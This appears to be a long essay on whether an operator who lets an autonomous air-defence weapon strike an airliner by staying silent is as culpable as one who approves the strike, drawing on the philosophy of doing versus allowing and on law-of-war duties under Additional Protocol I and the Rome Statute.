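Some critics doubt that the bathroom cases match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Scott Hill, who points out that Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, whereas Smith could not merely let his cousin die. Hill adds a third case, in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him instead of leaving him to drown. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

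The equivalent at a console would be an operator whose exception-based weapon is about to destroy the airliner anyway, and who presses an acceptance key to take part. That operator is disturbing, perhaps because they want to kill the passengers personally, beyond wanting them dead. But Hill's example doesn't show that A is worse than B, because A had no weapon that would fire without approval and so never turned down the chance to let the passengers die.

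Frances Kamm offers another test of whether Smith and Jones are equal. She thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. It is hard to be confident about a case so unrealistic, and Kamm's question is about what a wrongdoer can be made to give up for the victim. Two equally reckless drivers may deserve the same blame even if only one hits somebody and owes compensation. Similarly, A might owe the victims more than B does without being more blameworthy.

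The philosopher Shelly Kagan raises a more general objection. His 1988 article *The Additive Fallacy* criticises the method of matched pairs for assuming that a factor that makes a moral difference in one place makes the same difference everywhere, as if each factor added a fixed amount to a total. Even if the bathroom cases suggest that the distinction never matters, other matched pairs seem to show that it does. In an example from Woollard's companion survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, a rescuer is driving two injured men to hospital and sees a boulder rolling towards a third man, Charlie. The two men will die if the rescuer stops to save Charlie, and the rescuer may drive on. In the companion case, the boulder blocks the road, and the rescuer can get through only by pushing it onto Charlie. Most people think this is wrong, although the same people live and die in both cases.

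Kagan also asks why moral factors should add up, when they might multiply or combine in some other way. The earlier calculation, in which k multiplies the harm of a wrongful approval, shows how such a factor can make no visible difference in some cases. A and B both know that the aircraft is an airliner, so there is no threat to stop, and neither has a justification whether k is 1, 3 or 100. But for the operator who was only 60% sure of a real attack, whether it was right to approve depended on k. The distinction could therefore matter a great deal to an operator in doubt, even if comparing A and B reveals no difference.

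A's and B's motives in the bathroom cases are so bad that they may also hide a smaller difference between what the two did. Woollard borrows a comparison from Richard Trammell: if two wines taste the same after someone has mixed green persimmon juice into both, it doesn't follow that the wines are the same.

Quinn's reply to Rachels relies on his view that the distinction is mainly about justification. His example is the right to privacy at home. The police can enter a house without permission for reasons that would not justify a neighbour's doing so, so the right is weaker against the police. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. According to Quinn, blame for violating a right depends far more on the motive and the expected harm than on how easily other considerations can override the right.

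Foot could then be right that approving a strike takes more justification than failing to abort one. Rachels could also be right that A and B are equally to blame, because they had the same motives and expected the same harm.

### Kagan's search for a test

In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan attacks the distinction between doing and allowing by asking whether anyone can state a test that separates them. One simple test is whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. A swimmer whom someone holds under water would have been better off, but a swimmer whom someone fails to rescue would have drowned anyway.

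Kagan gives a counterexample to the test. A king's youngest son wastes his inheritance and begs his elder brother, who is now king, for food. The brother refuses, and the younger man starves. Had the elder brother never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test implies that the elder brother killed him, when he plainly let him starve.

The test works no better for an operator at a console. If B had never existed, somebody else would have been on duty. By the test, B did harm if that person would have aborted the strike but only allowed it if that person would have dozed off, so the verdict on B depends on who the replacement would have been.

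Imagining an empty chair instead gives the expected answers for A and B, as Donagan's similar test did, but it also has counterexamples. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done exactly the same, but Franz still killed the victim.

The obvious remedy, which is to leave the person in place and take away only what they did, erases the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The airliner would have survived if A had not approved the strike, and also if B had not let the time run out, so both count as doing harm. So does anyone who watches a swimmer drown, since the swimmer would have lived if the onlooker had reacted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Kagan and Bennett among the critics who hold that no account of the distinction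 can both fit people's intuitions and matter morally.

Woollard replies that these tests wrongly assume that a person who does harm must make the difference to whether it happens. In another of Howard-Snyder's examples, an assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Woollard gives Baxter a bulletproof shield, so that Victor will die whatever Sassan does, but Sassan still kills him. Philosophers of causation have long recognised that a cause remains a cause even when a backup was ready to produce the same effect.

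Woollard suggests applying the test to the person's behaviour instead of the harm. If A had never existed, it would not be true that A pressed the approval key, but if B had never existed, it would still be true that B did not press the abort key. A's contribution is therefore an action and B's an inaction, whoever else might have been on duty. This answers Kagan's doubt about whether anyone can distinguish action from inaction, at least at a console with ordinary keys, but it gives no reason to blame B less. Woollard uses such tests to separate action from inaction, and treats the distinction between doing and allowing as a further question.

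### Quinn's two trains

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, bases the distinction on action and inaction, and argues that harmful action is harder to justify. He classifies each case by the person's "most direct contribution" to the harm. One contribution is less direct than another if it explains the harm only by explaining the other. When Foot's rescuers leave one man to the tide and hurry to save five people, their journey explains the man's death only because it explains why they didn't save him. Their most direct contribution is therefore the failure to save him, which is an inaction. When they run over a man on the road, their most direct contribution is an action.

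Under this part of Quinn's account, B merely allowed the deaths, because B only left a key alone. But Quinn also covers harm done by objects and forces that a person has some power to control. Quinn calls a person's agency positive, meaning that they do harm, when their most direct contribution to the harm is an action, either their own or an object's. Their agency is negative when their most direct contribution is a failure to prevent the harm. Two imaginary train cases show when an object's action counts as a person's contribution.

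In the first case, rescuers are travelling by special train to save five people who will soon die, so every second counts. The driver has left the cab, and the rescuers have just taken over. The train is on automatic control and will keep going unless they brake. They see a man trapped on the track ahead. If they do nothing, the train will kill him.

In the second case, there has been an explosion on a train. Stopping the train would be complicated and take time, so the people aboard set it to run forward automatically and rush back to treat five badly wounded passengers. While treating them, they learn that a man is trapped on the track far ahead. They must either return to the cab to save him or stay to save the five.

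Quinn holds that it would be wrong to let the first train run on, but permissible to stay with the wounded on the second. In both cases the train kills one man while five others live, nobody wants the man dead, and nobody touches a control at the moment of choice. The cases differ in whether the rescuers want the train to keep moving. Those on the first train need it to go forward to reach the five, and the same movement crushes the man. Those on the second don't need it to go anywhere, and could treat the wounded just as well if its brakes came on by accident.

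Quinn therefore counts the first group as doing harm through the train and the second as allowing harm. It does not matter whether the person who could stop the first train is its driver, has taken over from the driver, or only has access to a brake beside the track. The clause could apply to an operator who neither started the weapon nor chose its mode.

B wants the airliner shot down and leaves the abort key alone so that the weapon will do it. If the launcher had jammed, B's plan would have failed. On Quinn's account, B does harm through the weapon, and strictly speaking, B's case is worse than that of the rescuers on the first train, who would have been delighted if the trapped man had survived.

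A closer parallel to those rescuers would be an operator whose exception-based weapon is about to fire at a missile chasing the plane with five people aboard. The shot will also destroy the glider. The operator regrets this but wants the interceptor to reach the missile, so he or she lets the abort window close. In Foot's terms, the operator may only be allowing a sequence to continue. For Quinn, letting the window close is positive agency, just as approving the shot would be.

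The second train resembles a console where the battery has wrongly begun to engage both the plane and the glider. The operator uses the available seconds to stop the launch at the plane, and it is then too late to stop the one at the glider. The operator would have been relieved if the launcher aimed at the glider had jammed. Failing to stop that launch is negative agency, which the need to save the five can justify.

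| Person who lets the window close | What a jammed launcher would mean for that person's purpose | On Quinn's account |
|---|---|---|
| B, who wants the airliner destroyed | The plan fails | Does harm |
| An operator who wants the interceptor to reach a missile beyond the glider | The plan fails | Does harm |
| An operator busy stopping a launch at another aircraft | No loss | Allows harm |
| C, still checking what the aircraft is | No loss, and more time to check | Allows harm |
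| D, who never noticed the alert | D has no purpose that involves the launch | Allows harm |

The account also applies to an ordinary, conscientious operator. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, the operator judged 784 threats to be real. If the console has only an abort control, the operator responds to those threats by waiting, wanting the weapon to fire. All 784 launches would involve positive agency and need as much justification as 784 approvals. This result is attractive because operators who have made up their minds cannot lower the standard they must meet by doing nothing.

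Quinn's account also makes the strength of the required justification depend on why the operator kept still, which has an odd result. Quinn gives no such figures, but suppose again that a missed threat and a wrongful strike are equally harmful and that k is 3. Two exception-based operators are each 60% sure that an aircraft is hostile. One wants the missile to fly in case the aircraft is an attacker, and so must be more than 75% sure. The other lets the launch proceed only because another track needs attention, and must be more than 50% sure. Only the second operator may let the weapon fire, although both have the same evidence and both keep still.

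### Finding out what a silent operator wanted

Since B, C and D all leave the same log, an investigator may not be able to tell which of them was at the console, and a malicious operator has good reason to claim to have been busy with another track. Messages, remarks to colleagues or a history of prompt aborts might identify B, but often there will be no such evidence. In a consent-based mode, an approval is at least good evidence that the operator meant the weapon to fire, even if it doesn't show what the operator thought the target was.

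Even an honest operator may find the question hard to answer. Suppose that pressing the abort key would reset the whole battery and leave it defenceless for thirty seconds. The operator suspects that the target is harmless but doesn't abort, because other threats are approaching. The operator wants to keep the battery ready, and would achieve that even if this one missile failed to ignite. By the test that clears the people treating the wounded, the operator merely allows the strike. But an operator who doesn't abort partly to keep the battery ready and partly because the target might be hostile is much harder to classify.

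Quinn's own use of the test has a similar problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could switch it to a side track where it would kill one. Quinn argues that a bystander who leaves the switch alone to spare the one person must want the trolley to continue past the switch, and so does harm to the five. On this view, either choice is positive agency, and it is better to kill one than five. But the bystander only needs the trolley to stay off the side track. If it broke down before reaching anybody, the one person would be just as safe. If the possibility of an accidental stop clears the people on the second train, it should clear this bystander too.

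Quinn's conclusion also conflicts with what most people think, which is that the bystander may switch the trolley but does not have to. Kamm pointed out that if Quinn were right, the bystander would have a duty to switch it, and others might be permitted to force a reluctant bystander to do so. Quinn accepted this, except where the bystander blamelessly disagrees with the argument.

Quinn's account is harder to use for settling blame when the operator is indifferent. An operator might know that the aircraft is an airliner, have nothing against the passengers, and not be bothered to reach for the key. A jammed launcher would make no difference to this operator's plans. By Quinn's test, the operator merely allows the deaths, whereas B does harm. Few people would think the indifferent operator much less blameworthy than B, and some would find the indifference more chilling.

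Quinn has an answer, since he makes blame depend mainly on motive and expected harm, and not caring about an airliner full of people is a dreadful attitude. But the same answer makes the clause about objects less important for B. We could blame B as much as A for knowingly letting the passengers die out of malice, without first deciding whether B did harm through the weapon. The clause matters more for someone with a decent purpose, like the operator who would sacrifice the glider, because that operator can offer a justification and we have to decide whether it is strong enough.

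Quinn's account helps little with C and D. Neither kept still in order to let the weapon fire, so both merely allowed the deaths, but that doesn't settle whether C was too slow or D should have been awake. C's classification could also change in the last second. If C gives up on the check and decides to let the missile go to be on the safe side, C wants the launch and falls under the clause about objects, but not if the window closes just before that decision.

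### Barriers, triggers and earlier choices

Bennett mainly objects that Quinn's account relies on a difference between action and inaction without explaining it. Pushing a boulder seems to be an action, but it can also be described as failing to leave the boulder where it was. Woollard agrees that Quinn leaves a gap, and suggests filling it with the test that asks what would still be true of someone if they had never existed. The test works well enough for pressing a key.

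Cases where someone removes a protection are harder. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a person jumping from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put in place. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper, but McMahan thinks that if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter only allows the jumper to die. On Quinn's account, both seem to kill the jumper, because both contribute an action. Quinn suggested that "special amendments" might deal with such cases but never explained what they were.

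McMahan proposes that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs that person's continuing effort or has not yet begun to work. Suppose an operator can delay a launch only by holding down a key, and lets go to stop another launch. On this proposal, the operator allows the delayed strike. If a colleague had instead locked the launcher and the operator unlocked it, the operator would be doing harm. Quinn would need one of the missing amendments to conclude that the operator who lets go of the key allows harm.

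Barriers also complicate A's side of the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonathan Schaffer's observation that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. A consent-based weapon that has already tracked and selected its target might work similarly, with A's approval releasing a software lock. If removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm, as some followers of Foot hold, then A would only have allowed the deaths, and A and B would be alike.

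Samuel Rickless thinks that removing a barrier is a way of allowing harm, but he makes an exception for cases like opening the trapdoor under an innocent man with a noose around his neck. Nothing was threatening the man beforehand, so opening the trapdoor starts the fatal sequence. The airliner above A's battery was in no danger until A approved the strike, so on that reasoning A still did harm, regardless of how the lock worked.

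Quinn's second train raises a different problem, because the people aboard themselves set it to run automatically. Jason Hanna examines what people owe when their own earlier act is about to kill. In one of Hanna's examples, someone poisoned a teapot in the morning and can now either warn the one person who will drink from it or save five others from drowning. It seems the poisoner must give the warning, although someone who had poisoned nobody should save the five. But the poisoner may not run over an innocent person on a narrow mountain road to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. Letting one's own earlier act kill therefore seems harder to justify than ordinary letting die but easier than killing.

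An operator who switched the battery to its exception-based mode and then became busy with another track may be in that middle position. The operator's duty to come back and check would be stronger than a passer-by's, but probably weaker than the poisoner's, because switching on the mode may have been reasonable. If so, Quinn's account is too lenient towards that operator, and perhaps towards the people who set the second train running.

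The last group of objections concerns Quinn's reason for giving rights against harm priority over rights to help. Quinn argues, much as Woollard later did, that people would have no real say over their own bodies without this priority. Howard-Snyder replies that any division of rights would provide some say. For example, Quinn's argument would equally support an arbitrary rule that gave priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

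Woollard tries to fill this gap with the argument about harmful imposition. That argument supports the priority of rights against harm, but it doesn't obviously support Quinn's clause about objects. On Woollard's account, someone connected to a harm only by something they didn't do is normally just allowing it. B is connected to the strike by not pressing a key, and wanting the missile to fly doesn't add a movement to the sequence. Quinn and Woollard can therefore classify B differently, even though both ground the distinction in people's authority over their own bodies.

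According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard has since argued that how the distinction applies to people who use and design machines depends partly on norms and conventions that society has not yet settled. Suppose a battery's crew treats silence as agreement, as a committee does when its chair asks for objections. An operator who knows this and lets the window close has told the rest of the crew that the strike should go ahead. B's silence would then be very close to A's approval, even without Quinn's clause. D's silence would look the same to the crew, although D had agreed to nothing.

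## The view that a duty to stop the weapon makes the omission count as an act

Someone can accept that B only allowed the airliner's passengers to die and still hold that B's conduct was as serious as A's, because stopping mistaken launches was B's job. A passer-by and a lifeguard who watch a swimmer drown both let a person die, but the lifeguard had agreed to prevent drownings, and people relied on that when they went into the water. The corresponding doctrine in criminal law, commission by omission, treats failing to prevent a harm as causing it if the person had a duty to prevent it and could have done so.

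This view can apply to operators whom Rachels's and Quinn's arguments don't cover. Rachels compares people who decided to let someone die, and Quinn's clause about objects applies only to an operator who wants the weapon to fire. But people can also breach a duty through carelessness, so C, who was still checking the aircraft, and D, who never noticed the alert, may have breached one.

An omission that breaches a duty is comparable in gravity to an act only when the state of mind is also the same. A lifeguard who misses a drowning swimmer while looking at a phone does something less bad than holding the swimmer under. By contrast, in 1918 an English court upheld the murder convictions of a father and his partner who had deliberately starved his young daughter. Germany's criminal code can treat an omission as equivalent to an act if the person was legally responsible for preventing the result,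 but it still allows a lighter sentence for the omission.

### Starting the danger and taking over the watch

English criminal law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, so judges have had to explain why particular people must act. In two well-known cases, the defendant had caused the problem himself.

In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), a driver stopped his car with a wheel on a policeman's foot and moved it only after the policeman had told him to several times. The lower court could not be sure that Fagan had driven onto the foot on purpose, and he argued that leaving the car there was only an omission. Two of the three judges agreed that an omission could not be an assault, but they upheld the conviction because they saw driving onto the foot and staying there as one continuing act. It became an assault, they held, once Fagan meant the car to stay. The third judge,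 Bridge, dissented because Fagan had done nothing after the car stopped, and the car's own weight had kept it on the foot.

In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his conviction for arson but preferred not to treat his conduct as one continuing act. Lord Diplock reasoned that people who discover they have accidentally started a fire are responsible for doing what they can about it, such as calling the fire brigade.

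Suppose B had switched the battery to its exception-based mode earlier in the shift, for good reasons and with no airliner in range. The reasoning in *Fagan* might treat switching on the mode and letting it run as one continuing act, which became criminal when B decided to let the weapon hit the airliner. Bridge would presumably have replied that the weapon was running by itself, just as the car was standing by itself. *Miller* avoids that dispute. Switching on the mode was not a crime, just as falling asleep with a cigarette was not, but B, like Miller, knew of the danger in time to stop it.

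If somebody else had switched the weapon on, neither case would give B a duty. If a second squatter had noticed Miller's mattress smouldering, English law would not have required that person to do anything. The operator who switched the weapon on might be asleep in barracks, unaware of the airliner and unable to abort the launch. If starting the danger were the only source of a duty, a change of shift could leave nobody with a duty to stop the launch.

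The operator's job solves this problem. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a railway gatekeeper went to lunch and left a level-crossing gate open. A train hit a cart on the crossing and killed a man, and a court convicted the gatekeeper of manslaughter. He had opened the gate himself, but the judge also based the decision on his job of protecting people using the crossing. B's superiors likewise put an operator at the console to stop launches like this one, and the rest of the crew relies on that operator regardless of who switched the weapon on.

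| Reason for holding the operator responsible | Does it cover an operator who took over a running weapon? | Does it cover an operator who never noticed the alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing act (*Fagan*) | No | No, because the operator never formed the guilty intention |
| Having created the danger (*Miller*) | No | No, because the operator did not know of the danger |
| Holding the supervisor's post | Yes | Yes, for offences that require only carelessness |

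Courts have already convicted someone who was supervising an automated machine. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) describes an American whose Tesla was on Autopilot when it ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. The automation seems to have made no difference to the conviction, because the driver still had to stay alert. The driver had switched on Autopilot and was also sitting in the driver's seat, so the case doesn't show which of the two mattered.

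### Articles 57 and 86

The law of war contains more specific duties. War crimes must be connected with an armed conflict, so assume that all four operators are on duty during a war between states.

The main treaty is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), adopted in 1977 to protect the victims of international armed conflicts. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Protocol's definition of an attack includes violence in defence, so an air-defence launch can count as one.

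These provisions are harder to apply to an airliner in flight, because Article 49(3) largely limits them to warfare that may affect civilians on land. A defence lawyer could use that limit to contest a charge under the Protocol. But the duty to cancel an unlawful attack also exists in customary law, which binds states independently of the treaty. Article 57(4) also requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in air operations, and an operator who knowingly lets a missile hit an airliner has hardly taken them.

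Article 57(2)(b) does not name the person who must cancel or suspend the attack. The neighbouring duty to verify targets applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which might not include someone who only watches a console. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law at the Asser Institute, follows the lawyer William Boothby in reading the duty to cancel or suspend as also binding the people who execute an attack. Bo concedes that monitoring an attack may differ from executing it. The British military manual gives some support to the wider reading. It extends responsibility for precautions down to individual soldiers who have some discretion in how the attack is carried out, and an operator with a working abort key can decide whether the attack continues.

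Article 86 connects these duties to criminal law. It requires states to repress grave breaches, the Protocol's most serious war crimes, that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". Grave breaches include wilfully making civilians the object of an attack and thereby causing death or serious injury, but not failing to verify a target or suspend an attack. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove more than a breach of Article 57. The charge would be that B attacked civilians, and Article 86 would support the argument that B did so by leaving the key alone.

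That argument is harder to make under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Apart from a rule on commanders and other superiors, the statute has no general provision on omissions. Its negotiators drafted one but deleted it, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies. The statute also defines attacking civilians as a crime of conduct, so the prosecutor need not prove that anybody died. Lawyers usually apply commission by omission to crimes of result, which require a death or other harm that the defendant could have prevented. The offence in Additional Protocol I, which requires death or serious injury, fits the doctrine better. B might therefore be easier to convict in a national court that applies the Protocol than at the ICC.

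### Bo's case for holding the supervisor responsible

Bo (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asks whether failing to stop an autonomous weapon can be a war crime. The argument builds on an earlier post, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in which Bo predicted that such failures would be more common than deliberate attacks on civilians. In a typical case, a weapon programmed to destroy tanks would attack a bus full of civilians while its operator did nothing.

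Bo begins with the operator's duty. Lawyers dispute whether the law of war binds individuals directly, but most states put the duty to take precautions into their own laws, military manuals or rules of engagement, which do bind operators. Such a duty makes the operator what criminal lawyers call a guarantor, someone who must protect others from a particular danger. A guarantor may have to control dangerous people or dangerous things. Bo classes an autonomous weapon as a thing, so its supervisor is a guarantor much as the gatekeeper at the crossing was. The duty comes with the post, regardless of who switched the weapon on.

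The need for a duty is easy to overlook. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023), a summary of Bo's article, gives the example of someone who could easily have saved a drowning person but chose not to. In English law, those facts would be enough to convict a lifeguard or the person's parent, who would have a duty to attempt a rescue, but not a passing stranger.

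The operator must also have been able to do what the duty required. Bo quotes the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, who hold that this depends on the practical possibility of taking precautions, including knowledge of the risks, rather than on formal authority. An operator whose abort key was broken lacked that possibility, which matches the result in Fischer's "Sharks" case. An operator whose screen showed nothing that could have raised a doubt also lacked it.

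From these conditions Bo concludes that liability for omissions can partly close the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody will be criminally responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. It does so only where a human could really have supervised the weapon and stopped it. This limit is fair to operators, but it means that an army that shortened the veto window from thirty seconds to one would make wrongful strikes more likely and its operators harder to convict. As a remedy, Bo proposes a treaty duty to keep such weapons under human control.

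Bo also suggests that causation and the operator's state of mind are easier to establish for an omission than for an act carried out through an unpredictable machine. This seems right for causation, since a court need only ask whether an abort would have saved the airliner. The claim about state of mind is less convincing, because the console's log does not distinguish B from C or D.

### Checking a target that did not exist at activation

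The duty to suspend an attack arises only when its unlawfulness becomes apparent. Operators who never look closely at a target may therefore be less open to blame than operators who do, depending on when the separate duty to verify the target ends.

The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates it. In its view, only humans can judge whether an attack is lawful, and the weapon selects its targets without them once activated. Users must therefore make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. This puts most of the responsibility for checking on whoever activates the weapon. But if the attack began at activation, it is already under way when the veto window opens, so the duty to cancel or suspend it also applies to the later supervisor.

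Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can finish verifying a target at activation. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military. Sari divides this work into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. An operator can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but can't confirm at activation whether a vehicle the sensor detects later is a rocket launcher or a lorry, because there is no particular vehicle to check yet.

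Similarly, the crew of an air-defence battery can settle beforehand that attacking aircraft are lawful targets, but not whether a radar track that appears an hour later is one. That check is still unfinished when the veto window opens, so an operator cannot reply that somebody settled the question when the battery was switched on.

Sari allows a machine to finish the check if it is reliable enough and involving a human would take too much time. But where people could feasibly do some of the checking better, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. A gun defending a ship against missiles in open water might therefore do the last check itself. The case for leaving out the operator would be much weaker for a long-range battery near a civilian air route with a minute to spare.

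C then has to know how much certainty is required. According to Sari, Norway permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". An operator who is 60% sure that an aircraft is hostile would meet Norway's standard but probably not the French or Spanish one. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistake.

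The earlier condition for letting a strike go ahead, pM > (1 − p)W, has this flexible form. It is equivalent to

p > W / (M + W)

If a wrongful strike is three times as bad as a missed threat, the operator must be more than 75% sure that the target is hostile. But if a missed threat is nine times as bad as a wrongful strike, anything over 10% is enough, and the operator may let the weapon fire at an aircraft that is probably harmless. Norway's rule would forbid firing in that case. Such a legal minimum protects civilians even when the calculation favours firing, which is hard to explain if the only aim is to minimise expected harm.

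### What the operator must have intended

An operator who breaches a duty they could have fulfilled commits a war crime only if they also have the intent and knowledge required by Article 30 of the Rome Statute. As Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, the ICC confirmed in *Katanga* that foreseeing and accepting a risk does not satisfy this requirement. An operator who is virtually certain that civilians will die satisfies it even without wanting their deaths.

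The mental element in Additional Protocol I is "wilfully", which courts have read more broadly. Gaeta notes that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have required intent to attack but only recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 40% chance that the target is an airliner and lets the launch proceed to avoid writing a tedious report. The operator is reckless but far from certain. A national court that accepted omissions could convict on the broader reading of the Protocol, but the ICC probably could not.

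Knut Dörmann, who wrote a commentary on the war crimes in the Rome Statute, takes a narrower view. According to Bo, he holds that failing to suspend an attack is a war crime only if the failure shows an intent to attack civilians or others whom the law protects. Bo objects that this would leave a large gap, because most failures to stop a weapon will be reckless or negligent.

The text of the treaties somewhat favours Dörmann, since neither treaty lists a breach of precautions as a crime. Bo can answer that Article 86 would achieve little if omissions never counted in their own right. This disagreement hardly affects the comparison of B with A, because B intended the passengers' deaths and so meets both Dörmann's condition and Bo's. If an omission is to be judged as grave as an approval, it is reasonable to require the same intent for both. The operator who wanted to avoid a report did something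 appalling but lacked that intent, so the omission was not equivalent to A's approval.

### Who carries out the attack

Gaeta suggests a way to convict some operators without a doctrine of omissions. On Gaeta's account, a person who employs a weapon in an attack performs the act of attacking, even if software picks the target or malfunctions. The same is true of someone who fires an ordinary missile that malfunctions and hits a school. Whether that person committed a crime depends on what they knew and intended.

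If B switched on the weapon, B performed an act, but B did not yet intend to harm an airliner. A prosecutor would need to connect the earlier act with the later intention, as the majority did in *Fagan*. The ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation would help, because the attack would still be going on when B recognises the airliner and decides to let it be destroyed.

The wording of the offences may link B to the attack even if somebody else switched the weapon on. Gaeta observes that "directing" an attack seems to include every step of the decision-making, whereas "launching" or "making" one seems limited to the use of violence. The Rome Statute criminalises "directing" attacks against civilians, so B's decision during the veto window that the strike should go ahead could count as a step in directing it, especially if the crew treats silence as agreement. No court has tested this.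 Bo (2025) reports in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that, as of 2025, there had been no war-crimes prosecution involving an autonomous weapon.

Some lawyers have proposed treating the weapon as a soldier and its user as the soldier's commander. Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, commanders are criminally responsible if they knew, or in some circumstances should have known, of their subordinates' crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Applying this doctrine would make it much easier to convict a supervisor who overlooked an alert, because the ICC's standard for military commanders includes crimes they should have known about, while the court ordinarily requires intent and knowledge.

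*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) explains that the proposal fails because superior responsibility depends on a relationship between people. Courts look for signs of this relationship, such as the power to give orders, promote and discipline, but nobody can discipline a missile battery or deter it with the threat of prison. A user can withdraw a weapon or restrict where it operates, but that is true of every weapon. The doctrine also requires a subordinate who has committed a complete crime, including its mental element, and a machine cannot have the necessary intent.

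The same requirement limits the responsibility of B's commander. If B commits a war crime, the commander may be responsible for failing to prevent it. If D merely fails to notice an alert, D has probably committed no war crime, so the commander has none to answer for as D's superior.

The state's responsibility does not depend on proving any individual's guilt. The lawyer Bérénice Boutin looks for a causal link between human conduct and the unlawful strike. Where an operator has only a limited ability to override the weapon, she finds that link in the conduct of the leaders who authorised its use and set its limits. Gaeta thinks there is no need to look for this link, because an attack by a state's armed forces is an act of that state whatever weapon they use. The state could owe compensation for the airliner even if none of its operators had committed a crime.

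### How the law would treat the four operators

The table assumes that all four knew how to use the console, that the abort key worked, and that the national court accepts omissions as a way of committing war crimes.

| Operator | National court applying Additional Protocol I | International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|
| A | War crime | War crime |
| B | War crime by omission | Probably a war crime if letting the strike proceed counts as directing it |
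| C | War crime only if C was reckless | Probably no war crime |
| D | Probably no war crime | No war crime |

B could be convicted whether or not B had switched on the weapon, since B had a duty as supervisor, time to act and the same intent as A. If an operator visiting the control room from another unit recognised the airliner and kept quiet out of malice, many people would blame the visitor nearly as much as B, but a court might find no duty on which to base a charge. The duty therefore better explains why the law can punish B as an attacker than why B is a bad person.

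C's case depends on what C knew when the window closed. If the window was too short for a competent check, C was unable to complete the verification. C could still have aborted, but the duty to suspend arises only when the strike's unlawfulness becomes apparent, and it had not become apparent to C. If C was merely slow, C may have breached the duty to verify without committing a war crime. C would be reckless if C saw that the aircraft was sending a civilian signal, realised that it was probably an airliner and let the strike go ahead anyway.

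D may have breached the supervisor's duty more plainly than C did, for instance by falling asleep. But D did not know about the airliner and so could not have intended to destroy it. More likely charges are negligent killing under national law or a military offence such as sleeping on duty, which armed forces can punish even when nobody is hurt. If D was dealing with thirty other alerts, even those charges would be hard to sustain.

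Some operators deliberately keep themselves ignorant. D might have muted the alerts after an earlier false alarm, or kept using the system after it had struck civilians, without asking why it had done so. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) argues that the unpredictability of modern AI gives users more opportunities to remain ignorant in this way, even after a strike has caused civilian casualties. An operator who muted the alerts to avoid deciding about them has a much worse excuse than one who missed an alert among thirty, although neither knew the airliner was there.

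## The view that responsibility moves to those who chose the mode

If D falls asleep at the console, the airliner flies on if the weapon is consent-based, but everyone aboard dies if it is exception-based. D does the same thing in both cases, and the outcomes differ because someone decided earlier what the weapon would do when nobody answered. On a fourth view of operator blame, whoever made that decision is mainly responsible for any strike that follows a lapse. That person is usually a commander, who chooses among the modes that designers have built.

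The example of the 1,000 alerts gives this view some support, since the same lapses led to 4 harmless targets being destroyed in the exception-based mode and none in the consent-based mode. The commander could have estimated how many aircraft the battery would hit by mistake, though not which ones, while an operator who dozes off seldom knows either.

B fits the view less well than C and D do. B's window also closed without a response, but B, unlike the commander who chose the mode, had decided to let the weapon destroy an airliner.

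### Taking away the approval step

A commander might reply that changing the mode only removed a safeguard, and that the passengers died because the computer made a mistake and the operator failed to correct it. Removing a safeguard is sometimes killing and sometimes letting someone die. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, McMahan (1993) gives the example of a person jumping from a burning building into a net. An enemy who takes the net away kills the jumper, but a firefighter who moves it does not. Woollard makes a similar distinction about a respirator. An enemy who sneaks into the hospital and turns it off kills the patient, but a doctor who turns it off with official approval lets the patient die.

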